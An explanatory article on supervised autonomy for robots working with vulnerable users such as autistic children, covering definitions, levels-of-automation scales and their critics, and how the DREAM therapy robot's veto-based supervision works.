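# Supervised autonomy for robots working with vulnerable users: what the term means and how operators keep control

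## What autonomy and supervised autonomy mean for a robot

Under supervised autonomy, a person sets a robot's goals, the robot chooses and carries out actions to meet them, and the person watches and can overrule or stop it. Researchers developed the idea in most detail for robots used in therapy with autistic children. It also comes up wherever robots deal with people who may struggle to protect themselves from a robot's mistakes, such as nursing-home residents, hospital patients and disabled people living at home.

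*How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children* (Esteban, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) describes therapy sessions that train imitation, turn-taking and joint attention (following another person's gaze to the same object). To practise imitation, a child sits at a low table about 30 centimetres from NAO, a small humanoid robot. The robot moves its arms, says "Do like me!" and waits for the child to copy it. A therapist sits with them and keeps the exchange going.

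In robot therapy, according to the European robotics association euRobotics, an additional therapist typically watches the session from out of the child's sight and steers the robot by remote control. Researchers call this Wizard of Oz, after the man behind the curtain in the story. It lets a robot with very little intelligence of its own show rich social behaviour. But every session needs another trained person, and because the robot keeps no record of how the child did, staff have to work that out afterwards. Esteban and colleagues thought the method unsustainable in the long run. Eight years later, *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (2025) reported that most robot therapy for the mental health of neurodivergent children still relied on it.

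Suppose the clinic removes the hidden operator and lets the robot run the session alone. Cameras and depth sensors track the child's gaze and movements, software estimates whether she copied the gesture and whether she is still interested, and the robot selects its next action. If she turns away in distress and the software classifies this as boredom, the robot may start clapping and playing music to regain her attention, without anyone checking that choice first.

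Under supervision, the same software makes the same choice, but the choice appears on the therapist's screen before the robot acts. If the choice is wrong, the therapist can pick something else during a short period called the veto window. If the therapist does nothing, the robot goes ahead. An override is any command that cancels, replaces or halts what the robot is doing or about to do. The supervisor is the person who can override a robot that otherwise acts by itself.

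### Autonomy, automation and the autonomy of persons

ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines autonomy in its robotics vocabulary as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The definition does not specify who chooses the tasks, so a robot can be autonomous even when someone else does. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review, counts a robot that people tell to fetch food or clean a room as fully autonomous if it handles every action itself. NAO is therefore no less autonomous when a therapist picks the imitation game, but it has almost no autonomy when a hidden operator picks each gesture.

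*Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* gives useful names to two capacities that people tend to confuse when they discuss autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the capacity to do a task without outside help, and self-directedness is the capacity to choose one's own goals. Designers of therapy robots aim for self-sufficiency and leave the choice of goals to the clinician.

Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees. According to a note in a draft of the ISO vocabulary, the degree depends on the quality of the robot's decisions and on its independence, and is always assessed for a particular application. In practice, researchers mostly look at independence. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers that mention autonomy. They found that 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous robot". Another 235 stated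 or implied a definition, and in 178 of those, about three quarters, autonomy meant how little a human operator does while the robot is running.

That measures the human's absence, and Kim and colleagues object to the assumption, often made with it, that 90% human involvement must leave 10% for the robot. A drone swarm can make decisions constantly while its operator is also hard at work. The robot and the therapist are likewise both busy in a supervised therapy session, and a single number for "how autonomous" the robot is would not show how much each is doing.

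The phrase "based on current state and sensing" separates autonomy from plain automation. A NAO that plays the same sequence of arm movements whatever the child does is automated. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one designer programs a robot to cross a room by going forward a metre, turning left and going forward another metre, while another gives it the destination and leaves the route to the robot. The distinction is not always clear, though. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* uses a definition of automation that includes technology that makes decisions, which would cover most robots described as autonomous. Kim and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to measure how much of a robot's behaviour its programmers left open. One could count the "if" statements in the code, but the code still determines what the robot does in any given situation.

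Esteban and colleagues' robot is on the border between automation and autonomy. Clinicians write a script for the session, and the robot normally proposes the next step in it. When the sensors suggest that the child has lost interest, the robot can leave the script and propose something to draw the child back in. Most of a good session is therefore close to automation. The robot exercises autonomy when the session goes off plan, which is also when a wrong choice is most likely to matter.

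In care settings, "autonomy" usually refers to people rather than to robots. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and philosophers use it for self-determination and for freedom from outside control. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) asked residents, relatives, caregivers, therapists and bystanders about a robot that reminds residents to attend therapy. All the groups took autonomy to mean the resident's right to decide, including the right to refuse the robot. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to try some persuasion before accepting a refusal.

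A robot's autonomy can conflict with its user's. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) reports that some focus-group participants wanted "autonomy" to mean the user's ability to make decisions, regardless of the robot's capabilities. It treats manipulation as a threat to that ability, especially when the user does not notice the robot's influence, and gives children and elderly people as examples. A robot that gets better at persuading people without help becomes more autonomous in the engineer's sense, but may well reduce the user's autonomy.

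### From remote manipulators to therapy

Supervised autonomy goes back to the problem of operating a mechanical arm from too far away. From the 1940s, nuclear laboratories used paired arms: the operator moved one, and the other copied its movements behind shielding and passed back any resistance it met. This worked well over short distances, and Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, examined what would happen over very long ones. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and at least 188 seconds to Mars and back. Operators facing such a delay make a small move, wait to see the result, then make another, so the time a job takes grows roughly in proportion to the delay. A job of twenty moves would require 52 seconds of waiting if the arm were on the Moon and more than an hour if it were on Mars.

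Ferrell and Sheridan's solution was to split control into two levels. A computer at the remote end would read the sensors and make simple, routine decisions. The person would step in from time to time to set the next subgoal, adjust the machine's settings, or make up for its limited judgement, and could guide the arm directly if necessary. They wrote of giving the remote device "a degree of autonomy", which they distinguished from building an independent robot that would have to cope with every contingency.

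The person in this scheme caught errors and also reduced the computer's search. Ferrell and Sheridan describe a gripper that has to move one block past another on a ten-by-ten grid. The gripper can be open or closed, and it and each of the two blocks can be in any of 100 places, so the computer has 2 × 100 × 100 × 100, or two million, possible arrangements to search. If the supervisor says "move the obstructing block first, then the other one", each step involves only the gripper and one block, which leaves 2 × 100 × 100, or 20,000, arrangements, a hundredth as many.

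They also credit a group at the Case Institute of Technology with the first computer-run manipulator supervised by an operator. It was meant to let a quadriplegic person handle objects such as tableware. The disabled user gave the orders in this early system, unlike in later work that puts a professional in that role and treats the user as the person in need of protection.

The phrase itself came later, from mobile robotics. Cheng and Zelinsky (1997), in *Supervised autonomy*, proposed it for driving robots at a distance, and Cheng and Zelinsky (2001), in *Supervised Autonomy*, developed it into a general framework. They objected to remote control that needed a constant stream of commands, because it left the operator responsible for every collision as well as the mission. They made the robot responsible for what they called self-preservation, so it would go round an obstacle or stop, then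 carry on. The operator gave instructions such as "go forward", "keep along" the wall and "go through" the door, saw the same camera picture the robot used, and afterwards got a plain account of what it had done.

Therapy researchers took up the idea in the 2010s, at first under other names. Thill and colleagues (2012) argued in *Robot-Assisted Therapy for Autism Spectrum Disorders with (Partially) Autonomous Control* that therapy robots needed much more autonomy to adapt to each child over long periods, with a therapist keeping ultimate supervision. Their keyword was "shared autonomy". By 2017 Esteban and colleagues, including Thill, were using the term "supervised autonomy", which they defined strictly: the therapist, psychologist or teacher sets particular goals, the robot works towards them by itself, and the supervisor can override every action before the robot executes it.

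The reason for giving robots autonomy has changed. Ferrell and Sheridan gave the machine autonomy because its operator could not be there. In therapy, the operator is sitting at the table, and the robot's autonomy is meant to save labour, while supervision is meant to keep its errors from reaching the child.

### Three readings of the term

Cheng and Zelinsky used the term "supervised autonomy" for a way to free people from constant monitoring, whereas Esteban and colleagues used it for an arrangement that lets a person vet every action. The term is used in three ways, so anyone who hears it applied to a robot has to ask which is meant.

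**The person can reject every action before it happens.** This is the definition Esteban and colleagues give, and in theory it offers the child the most protection, because the supervising therapist can stop a bad action before it starts. But the therapist has to judge one proposal after another, each in a short time, while also attending to the child. Any proposal the therapist doesn't reject counts as approved, including those the robot makes while the therapist looks away for a moment to comfort the child. It is also hard to lighten the therapist's workload this way, at least until the robot's proposals rarely need correcting.

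**The robot acts unless somebody stops it.** Cheng and Zelinsky's robot works this way, and so does much equipment whose makers never use the term. *Interprofessional and Agile Development of Mobirobot* (2026) describes a robot that leads exercises in children's therapy. Physiotherapists considered it essential to be able to pause, stop and resume the exercises. The supervisor can let most actions pass without a decision, but has to notice trouble after it has begun and react before it gets worse. That requires a clear view and a control within reach. The view can be awkward to arrange. Young patients with social anxiety liked being alone with Mobirobot and were uncomfortable with a visible camera, so their therapists watched through a window in the door.

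How closely people watch a robot under this arrangement depends on how much they trust it. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* gives the example of a delivery robot that a worker can leave alone between orders. But in an experiment that Ferrell and Sheridan report, operators could hand parts of a task to automatic routines, which ran with the display switched off. When the routines had bugs, the operators kept turning the display back on to reassure themselves, so the automation did not free their attention.

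**The robot acts and calls for help when it is unsure.** Kim and colleagues cite the roboticist Manuela Veloso, whose robots can choose to ask a human for help, an approach she calls symbiotic autonomy. Esteban and colleagues also want their robot to ask for help. Their software estimates a probability for each behaviour the child might be showing and can report that it has failed to recognise any of them. When a technical limit or an ethical problem prevents the robot from acting, they plan for it to switch to neutral behaviour and ask for the therapist, since freezing might look unnatural to the child.

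Of the three arrangements, having the robot call for help requires the least watching. The supervisor still has to be reachable and has to make sense of a situation they may not have been following. The arrangement also depends on the robot detecting its own failures, because it won't call if it makes a mistake with high confidence. Esteban and colleagues report that their system for reading facial expressions recognizes happiness better than other emotions, which look more alike. This is a problem because the expressions that should prompt a call to the therapist are the ones the software is worse at telling apart.

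Esteban and colleagues' design combines all three: a veto before each action, the power to overrule the robot at any time, and an alarm the robot can raise itself. *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* credits them with the supervised autonomy approach, but its summary mentions only that operators define goals and the robot works towards them autonomously. It leaves out the veto, which was the whole point of the 2017 definition. In surgery, *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists "supervised autonomy" as level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5.

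*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, argues against relying on any single label of this kind. It proposes that developers report separately what the robot can do, what its AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions, overrides the system and remains accountable. This is more cumbersome than a two-word label, but it would have prevented most of the confusion described above.

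### Who counts as a vulnerable user

A vulnerable user is someone who, because of age, illness or disability, is less able to foresee, refuse or escape what a robot does. This matters because ordinary safety design relies on the user. The user must be able to read a warning label, understand a warning sound, and reach a stop button and have the presence of mind to press it. Designers also let robots move slowly near people partly because they expect people to step back.

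Children may not understand what a robot can do. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) points out that children may tell a robot secrets they would keep from adults, without realizing that the robot may be recording those secrets and passing them on. It also asks whether an autistic child would recognize a robot's more-than-human capacities. A child may also refuse without words, by turning away or going quiet. One of the ethical requirements Esteban and colleagues list is that the robot should not persist when a child refuses to collaborate.

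A person with dementia may object clearly and then, minutes later, forget what the robot is or what it was doing. Patients may be weak, sedated or strapped into the machine that is exercising them. Many physically disabled people understand a robot well but cannot get out of its way.

These different gaps call for different protection. Someone who cannot move away needs a control they can work themselves far more than they need a stranger to approve each action. Many powered wheelchairs, for example, let the user choose the destination while the chair avoids obstacles, and users often dislike it when the chair takes over more than it has to. A diagnosis is also a poor guide to the protection a person needs. In *Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (2026), autistic adults set out their own terms for a training robot, including that it should, in one participant's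 words, "teach us to live without it." A preschool child with the same diagnosis could not negotiate such terms.

### Two reasons for supervision

Esteban and colleagues give two independent reasons for keeping a person in charge. The first is that the robot's choices are imperfect. They argue that every action in therapy should suit the goals of the treatment, the moment in the session and the child's state, and that no action policy available to them could guarantee this. The technical limits they list support this argument. The speech recognition handled only English, the toy tracking needed a plain white table, and large overlaps between bodies confused the tracking of joints. This reason depends on the state of the technology, and whether it still holds for newer robots is an open question.

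The other reason is that full autonomy may be undesirable with vulnerable children even if the robot performs perfectly. Esteban and colleagues cite "strong indications" of this, based partly on a survey in which 48% of respondents agreed and another 37% strongly agreed that using social robots in therapy for autistic children is ethically acceptable. Only 18% agreed and 8% strongly agreed when asked about robots that replace therapists in teaching skills.

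The gap is large, but the survey is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 22% of the respondents were parents of autistic children and 16% were therapists or teachers of such children; the rest were psychology students or people involved in organisations. Replacing a therapist also differs from letting a robot act without approval while the therapist is in the room, and someone could easily reject the first and accept the second. The autistic adults in the 2026 study made a similar distinction, asking for "a training tool" rather than a replacement. They were discussing the robot's purpose, and said little there about who should control it.

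The two reasons call for different kinds of supervision. If the worry is that the robot will choose badly, an operator can have a veto before each action, and the veto can loosen as the robot's choices improve. Concern about leaving a child alone with a machine requires someone to be present and responsible, even if the robot has not made a mistake in months. A therapist who approves the robot's proposals without paying attention does not meet that requirement.

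## Scales that grade how independent a robot is

Calling a robot "supervised" doesn't specify how the work is divided between person and machine. Engineers have used numbered scales to describe that division since 1978, when two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew up ten levels for underwater robots. Later researchers split that scale into several, adapted it to robots that work among people, or replaced it with measurements, and some critics would abandon levels entirely.

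### Ten levels for a single decision

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways for people to work the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles by remote control. A fully independent machine had its appeal, but nobody knew how to build one. According to Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Sheridan and Verplank suggested levels of automation as a way to get some of the benefits without one. Researchers usually cite the levels in a shortened form:

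| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Takes every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Decides whether to follow it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Must approve |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | May veto |
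| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | May never find out |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters a great deal in a therapy room. If the therapist looks away and doesn't respond, the robot waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Esteban and colleagues' therapy robot is at level 6 because it gives the therapist a window in which to veto an action. At level 7, the robot would play its loud music first and report it afterwards. The report might be useful for the clinic's records, but it would not help the child.

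The short list leaves out much of the original table, which ran to three pages. Sheridan and Verplank broke each level into functions, such as getting the options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it, and drew arrows between the human's functions and the computer's. At their level 6, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The short list changes this to "a restricted time to veto", so a designer who works from it could give a therapist one second to veto an action and still claim level 6.

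In *自動化レベル* ("Levels of automation"), Inagaki (2018) adds a level 6.5 to the list because earlier work with colleagues had shown that an important level was missing between 6 and 7. A robot could fall between the two, for example, by announcing an action and then doing it at once, which would warn the therapist without giving her time to object.

The numbering also varies between versions of the list. Beer, Fisk and Rogers, in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, print the lowest level twice, which moves the veto from level 6 to level 7 and leaves out the last level, where the machine ignores people altogether. "Level 7" can therefore mean that a therapist may stop an action or that she is told about it afterwards, so anyone relying on the number should check the wording.

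### A separate level for each function

Sheridan and Verplank's levels cover choosing an action and carrying it out. They do not cover how the machine gets its information or interprets it, although a robot that misreads a child has already gone wrong before it proposes anything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four functions, each with its own level from fully manual to fully automatic:

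- acquiring information, as a radar does when it scans the sky
- analysing information, for example by combining several readings into a prediction
- deciding on an action, such as a route that takes an aircraft around bad weather
- carrying out the action, as an autopilot does, or the automatic stapler in a photocopier.

Separate levels are useful because mistakes in some functions do more harm than mistakes in others. Beer and colleagues contrast a robot that fails to notice an obstacle with one that decides which medicine a patient should take, where an error could be fatal. In a questionnaire they cite, older adults wanted humans rather than robots to decide on medicines, but were less concerned about less critical tasks such as delivering them. A single level for a "medication robot" would cover both tasks, while separate levels let a designer fully automate delivery and leave the choice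 of medicine to humans.

Parasuraman and colleagues also intended their model to help designers choose levels of automation. A designer picks a provisional level for a function, then checks how it affects the operator's workload and situation awareness (how well the operator knows what is going on). The designer adjusts the level, considers how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be, and adjusts it again. This is necessary because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, a therapist who no longer picks the robot's gestures now has to judge the gestures that the machine picks.

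In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) varied the level of automation in a control task in which conditions kept changing. When people and the machine generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did so alone. When the machine selected the option, operators had less work and understood the situation better, but performance improved only slightly. The middle of a scale is therefore not necessarily a safe compromise. A therapist and a robot who both suggest the next activity could well do worse than either would alone, although the experiment did not test people who were also looking after a child.

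Beer and colleagues criticize the four-function model mainly for giving so little detail between "low" and "high". Two designers could both report a medium level of decision-making even if one's robot waits for approval and the other's does not.

### Sensing, planning and acting

Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) wanted a scale specifically for robots, since a robot has a body and has to cope with its surroundings. *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* defines autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan on that basis and act to reach a goal without external control. The goal can be "either given to or created by the robot", so this definition, like ISO's, leaves open who chooses it. A 2012 version of the definition allowed "little or no external control". Under the stricter 2014 wording, it is unclear how to count a veto that a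 therapist holds but never uses.

Before grading a robot, the designer has to answer three questions:

1. What task is the robot to perform?
2. What aspects of the task should it perform?
3. To what extent can it perform them?

A robot's grade can change with how its task is defined. A Roomba vacuum cleaner navigates and cleans a flat floor by itself. If the task also includes picking things up off the floor, emptying the dirt bin and cleaning the filter, the Roomba is only semi-autonomous. It cannot vacuum stairs at all. Similarly, NAO may need no help to demonstrate a gesture but a lot of help to teach a child to imitate.

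To answer the second and third questions, the designer divides the task into sensing, planning and acting. If a person steers a robot by remote control and the robot swerves around obstacles, it does some of the sensing and acting while the person does nearly all the planning. A robot that finds its own way to a place someone has named does most of all three, though the person still supplies the goal. Beer and colleagues then assign the robot to one of ten levels:

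1. Manual control: the person senses, plans and acts.
2. Teleoperation: the person operates the robot remotely and can have it help with part of an action, such as gripping.
3. Assisted teleoperation: the person operates the robot, but it can step in by itself, for example to avoid a collision.
4. Batch processing: the person makes the plan and the robot carries it out.
5. Decision support: both come up with plans, the person picks one and the robot carries it out.
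6. Shared control with human initiative: the robot does the whole task, and the person steps in if it has difficulty.
7. Shared control with robot initiative: the robot does the whole task and asks for help if it has difficulty.
8. Executive control: the person gives the robot a general goal and the robot does the rest.
9. Supervisory control: the robot does the whole task while the person monitors it continuously and can override it.
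10. Full autonomy: the robot does everything without human intervention.

Esteban and colleagues' robot does not fit a single level on this list. The therapist watches throughout and can override it, which suggests level 9, but the robot is also meant to call for help, as at level 7. It rates 9 out of 10 on this scale but 6 out of 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's, while "supervised autonomy" is only level 3 on the surgical scale. This scale's order is also debatable, because a robot that somebody has to watch continuously ranks above one that only needs a goal, and many people would call the second more independent.

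A robot can also change levels as it works, which researchers call adjustable autonomy. Beer and colleagues imagine someone remotely steering a robot around a cluttered home to fetch something. When the user has too much to do, the robot takes over obstacle avoidance, and when the workload drops, it hands control back. The user has to notice each change, because they could not learn the robot's current level from a fixed grade.

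### Timing how long the robot works alone

Grading a robot by level takes judgement, so some researchers measure time instead. Beer and colleagues describe a measure by Yanco and Drury that splits the time a task takes into autonomy, the percentage when the robot works on its own, and intervention, the percentage when a person controls it. A robot that picks out a medicine and hands it over by itself, but needs a person to direct it around the building, might have 75% autonomy and 25% intervention. Olsen and Goodrich measure "neglect time", how long a robot keeps making progress before it needs instructions or its performance drops below a useful threshold.

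These measures make sense for a robot that delivers linen but work badly in a therapy session. If a therapist overrides a robot four times in a 20-minute session and each override takes 30 seconds, the robot's autonomy is 90%, even though the therapist read every proposal and watched the child for the full 20 minutes. If a less attentive therapist missed two of the four bad choices, the figure would rise to 95%, so worse supervision would make the robot seem more autonomous.

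Beer and colleagues point out that other factors distort the time between interventions as a measure: how fast the robot moves, how quickly the user responds, how easy the controls are and whether the user trusts the robot too much or too little. They suggest also measuring the share of subtasks that the robot completes. This doesn't depend on time, but it counts waving an arm the same as recognising that a child is upset.

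Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, propose measuring how much of what a robot might do would succeed without help. They take every course of events that the robot's program could produce within a time limit, and call this set the robot's behaviour potential. The courses that reach the goal make up its success potential. Dividing the size of one set by the size of the other gives a measure they call fulfilment:

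fulfilment = success potential / behaviour potential

A robot with a fulfilment of 1 always succeeds unaided. One simulated robot has a low fulfilment. It has to cross a 17-by-17 grid from one corner to the opposite corner within 40 steps, but it moves in the direction it intends only 40% of the time, and it loses points when it moves towards a wall. The best strategy it can compute is to stay near the start, because the way to the goal runs through narrow passages where it would probably hit the walls. This robot never needs an operator, so a measure based on time without one would rate it fully independent, even though it rarely reaches the goal.

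A thermostat that only has to keep a room cool has a fulfilment of 1, although it can do almost nothing else. Goodrich and colleagues can calculate this because the goal is a temperature, but few goals in therapy are as clear. For example, a robot could get a child to copy a gesture in every session and still do little to help her play with other children.

### Grading a therapy robot function by function

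The table below rates Esteban and colleagues' robot and an imaginary second robot on the four functions, with acting split into moving and speaking because what a robot says can upset a child as much as what it does. A score of 1 means that a person does the job, 2 that the person and the robot share it, and 3 that the robot does it alone.

| Function | Supervised therapy robot | Imaginary robot |
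|---|---|---|
| Sensing the child | Sensors track her gaze and movements: 3 | Sensors track her movements, and the therapist enters where she is looking: 2 |
| Judging engagement | Software estimates whether she is interested: 3 | The therapist enters a judgement: 1 |
| Choosing the next step | The robot proposes and the therapist can veto: 2 | The robot chooses and nobody checks: 3 |
| Moving | The robot controls its own arms: 3 | The robot controls its own arms: 3 |
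| Speaking | The robot says lines that people wrote: 1 | The robot makes up its own sentences: 3 |
| Total | 12 out of 15 | 12 out of 15 |

Both robots score 80%, but a parent would have good reason to care which one works with their child. The supervised robot says only what clinicians have written for it, and the therapist can reject its next step. The hypothetical robot relies on a human to interpret the child's behaviour, then selects its own actions and speech without restriction.

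The total also hides a weakness in the supervised robot. The robot scores 3 for judging engagement, so if the software misclassifies distress as boredom, no one is required to correct it. The therapist can veto the clapping and music the robot then proposes, but the veto does not correct the misclassification, so the robot may well propose something similar a moment later.

The word "person" in the table also covers people in very different positions. The therapist sits with the child, whereas whoever wrote the robot's lines may be at home, unable to change them once the session has begun. The scores are also debatable. Perhaps sensing should get a 2, because the therapist is watching the child too. That would lower the total to 11 even though nothing in the session had changed.

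### The case against levels

Johnson and colleagues think levels are a poor basis for designing robots that work with people. One of their objections is that numbering the levels from 1 to 10 makes each one look more autonomous than the last, which may not be true. Authors who reprint Sheridan and Verplank's list often add to this impression by marking one end "low" and the other "high". A machine at level 3, which narrows the options to three, could have a lot of power if the person has no other way to find out what the options are. It may influence the outcome more than a machine at level 5, which carries out an action the person has approved.

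In therapy, aiming for the top level of an autonomy scale conflicts with the wish to keep an adult responsible however well the robot performs. Kim and colleagues quote a robotics paper that does set this aim, calling full autonomy "an essential objective".

The title of Sheridan and Verplank's table limits it to decision-making "for a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole systems. This causes a problem, because almost any machine is fully autonomous if someone defines its task narrowly enough. Johnson and colleagues use self-driving cars as an example. Vehicles in the Urban Challenge, a race run by the American defence research agency DARPA, had to find their way around a course without a driver. A car that could follow the road but not deal with traffic was semi-autonomous in the race, but would be fully autonomous on an empty road.

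A machine at level 6 can be described in three ways. It looks semi-autonomous because level 6 is in the middle of the scale. It is completely self-sufficient because it can do all the work. But in the example Johnson and colleagues use, it has no self-directedness, because it acts only at the human's request and under the human's direction.

Johnson and colleagues object mainly that levels ignore interdependence, the ways in which a person and a machine rely on each other as they work. The two are usually busy at once, but Sheridan and Verplank's list reads like a sequence of handovers, in which the machine proposes, the person approves and the machine acts. Level 6 only works if the person is monitoring the machine and can stop it, yet the list does not include a stop function. Johnson and colleagues would instead list what each side needs from the other. The person may need to know how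 the machine ranked the options, why it chose one and how confident it is. The machine may need information about which constraints apply and what its supervisor is doing. In a therapy session, the robot would benefit from a signal that the therapist is looking at the child and not at the screen, but level 6 does not cover this.

Kim and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, object that researchers use the word "autonomy" for several different things. One study found that people trusted a robot more when it had more autonomy, and another found that they trusted it less. Kim and colleagues think both could be right, because one study seems to have measured how rarely a human intervened and the other how well the robot could think. They distinguish six kinds of autonomy:

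- Operational autonomy is the usual measure, the human operator's absence.
- Intentional autonomy is how far the robot is working towards a goal that it represents internally.
- Shared autonomy is the degree to which the operator and the robot are both purposefully involved.
- Non-deterministic autonomy is how much of the robot's behaviour remains open before it starts.
- Cognitive autonomy covers reasoning and decisions, including moral ones.
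- Physical autonomy covers freedom to move and the energy to keep going.

A robot's operational, intentional and physical autonomy can vary separately. A robot that wanders at random has full operational autonomy, because nobody is controlling it, but no intentional autonomy. A small tabletop robot has little physical autonomy, however clever its software is. This protects a child because the robot cannot follow her across the room, but Sheridan and Verplank's scale does not measure that protection.

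The taxonomy is harder to use than a scale. In their review, Kim and colleagues found only four papers that used autonomy in the physical sense and three in the intentional sense, so most readers would need an explanation of the terms. The meaning of "full" autonomy is also unclear for every kind except operational autonomy.

Other critics doubt that levels can predict how well people and machines will perform together. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a special journal issue on whether research methods have kept pace with vehicle automation. The engineer David Kaber opened the issue with an article on the assumptions behind levels, and Jamieson and Skraaning replied that such models have shown little use in predicting performance. They quote a 1985 review of methods for dividing work between people and machines. The methods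 it covered all needed large amounts of data on human performance, and the review concluded that such data "do not now exist, and they probably never will".

### Why people still use levels

Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, offers a modest defence of the levels. They were meant to counter the idea, common in 1978, that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the list did not tell designers how to use it, but Sheridan and Verplank never meant it to. This answers the criticism that they wrote a bad design manual, but it doesn't address the complaint that other people have used their list as one.

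A better argument for these scales is that people need a shorthand. A hospital comparing five robots cannot read the code of each one, and a regulator has to set a threshold somewhere. Six definitions of autonomy, or a table of all the ways a therapist and a robot depend on each other, would be hard to fit on a purchasing form. Kim and colleagues note that papers on self-driving vehicles often refer to a scale by the Society of Automotive Engineers, which runs from 0 for no driving automation to 5 for full automation, and that medical robotics and unmanned vehicles have similar scales. According to Inagaki, people still use levels of automation in aviation, railways, cars and nuclear plants.

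Some evidence also suggests that levels are useful to designers. Beer and colleagues describe a study of scientists who used a distant robot to look for signs of life in a desert. At low autonomy, the operators did not understand what the robot could perceive. At medium autonomy they had trouble telling what it was doing, and at high autonomy they could tell what it was doing but not why. Knowing the level would have helped a designer decide what to put on the screen. However, this single case study does not show that levels can predict performance, which Jamieson and Skraaning doubt.

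Describing a robot by its autonomy level may also affect how responsible people feel for its actions. Beer and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot helped participants assemble Lego. Those who saw the robot as more autonomous blamed themselves less for mistakes. A therapist told that a robot is at "level 9" may likewise feel less responsible for what it does, even though level 9 on Beer and colleagues' scale requires someone to watch the robot continuously.

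Goodrich and colleagues suggest keeping Sheridan's levels for a limited purpose. They point out that the levels describe who is responsible for starting, ending or interrupting what the machine does. The levels presuppose the robot's abilities, so those need a separate description. For a robot that works with vulnerable people, the division of responsibility is usually more urgent to know, and words describe it more safely than a number. For example, a label would have room for "Judges the child's engagement by itself, proposes each step, therapist may veto, speaks from a script" in place of "level 6".

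## Approving each action before the robot takes it

Esteban and colleagues' therapy robot was developed in DREAM, a project that the European Commission funded from 2014 to 2019. According to CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, the aim was to build robots that could "operate autonomously for limited periods" while a therapist supervised. The project's engineers published their software and its clinicians ran randomised trials, so readers can follow a single action through the system and assess how well the arrangement worked.

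### From the child's movement to the robot's next action

Suppose the robot has just waved and said "Do like me!", and is waiting for the child to wave back. Three colour cameras and two Kinects, Microsoft sensors that also measure depth, cover the table. Software picks the camera with the best frontal view of her face, finds her irises and works out where she is looking. One Kinect tracks ten points on her body. The software corrects for her size and the way she is facing, then compares her movement with gestures it has learned, such as waving or holding out the arms like an aeroplane. The Kinect's microphones pick up speech, and the software estimates its direction and whether the child or the therapist was speaking.

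A first set of classifiers, trained on sessions that therapists had labelled, then gives a probability for every behaviour on the therapists' list. A second stage combines all of these probabilities, not just the highest, with the history of the session to estimate how engaged and motivated the child is and how well she is doing the task.

A program called the script manager tracks the session's progress. Therapists write the script in a graphical tool, and a step can include what the child should do and how long she has to do it. According to DREAM's *D6.3 Deliberative Subsystem* (2019), the engineers kept the script separate from the software that selects actions so that therapists could make an exercise harder or add a new one without anyone rewriting that software.

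If the child waves in time, the robot proposes the next step, such as praising her. The therapist's screen shows the proposal, the script, the child's estimated engagement and performance, and alternative actions. The therapist can choose another action, make the proposal run sooner, or let it run after a wait that the engineers describe only as "some period of time".

The action is still abstract ("wave", for example) because the same software is meant to work on different robots. A final component translates it into motor commands for NAO. When NAO has finished, the script manager gets a signal and moves to the next step. If the therapist replaced the robot's proposal, a learning method called SPARC can use the correction to make better proposals later.

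The robot was less autonomous in practice than in the 2017 design, which let it leave the script by itself to win back a bored child. DREAM's engineers reported two years later that in the version they had built for therapy, the robot followed the script and the therapist suggested any such departures.

### Why a misread child leads to a wrong proposal

The robot can only propose a suitable action if its assessment of the child is roughly right. DREAM's software sorted facial expressions into anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Under real-life conditions it recognised 63.71% of them correctly, compared with about 17% for random guessing among six equally common expressions. The developers reported better results than other methods of the time, but the software still misread more than a third of expressions. They found the emotions very hard to separate because children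 tend to show several at once.

Another 2019 DREAM report, *D6.5 Self-monitoring sub-system*, suggests a further reason. Researchers trained emotion recognition on acted emotions, which lack much of the subtlety of real ones, and speech recognition performed poorly for young children.

This doesn't mean that a third of the robot's proposals were wrong, because a facial expression is one clue among several, and when a session goes smoothly the next step comes from the script anyway. The more awkward cases are those in which the software detects a clue correctly but misinterprets it. For example, the system can recognise when a child covers her eyes. If NAO covers its eyes and the child then covers hers because she is upset, the software may count this as a successful imitation. NAO would then propose to praise her and carry on. A therapist sitting next to her would probably notice at once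 that she was upset.

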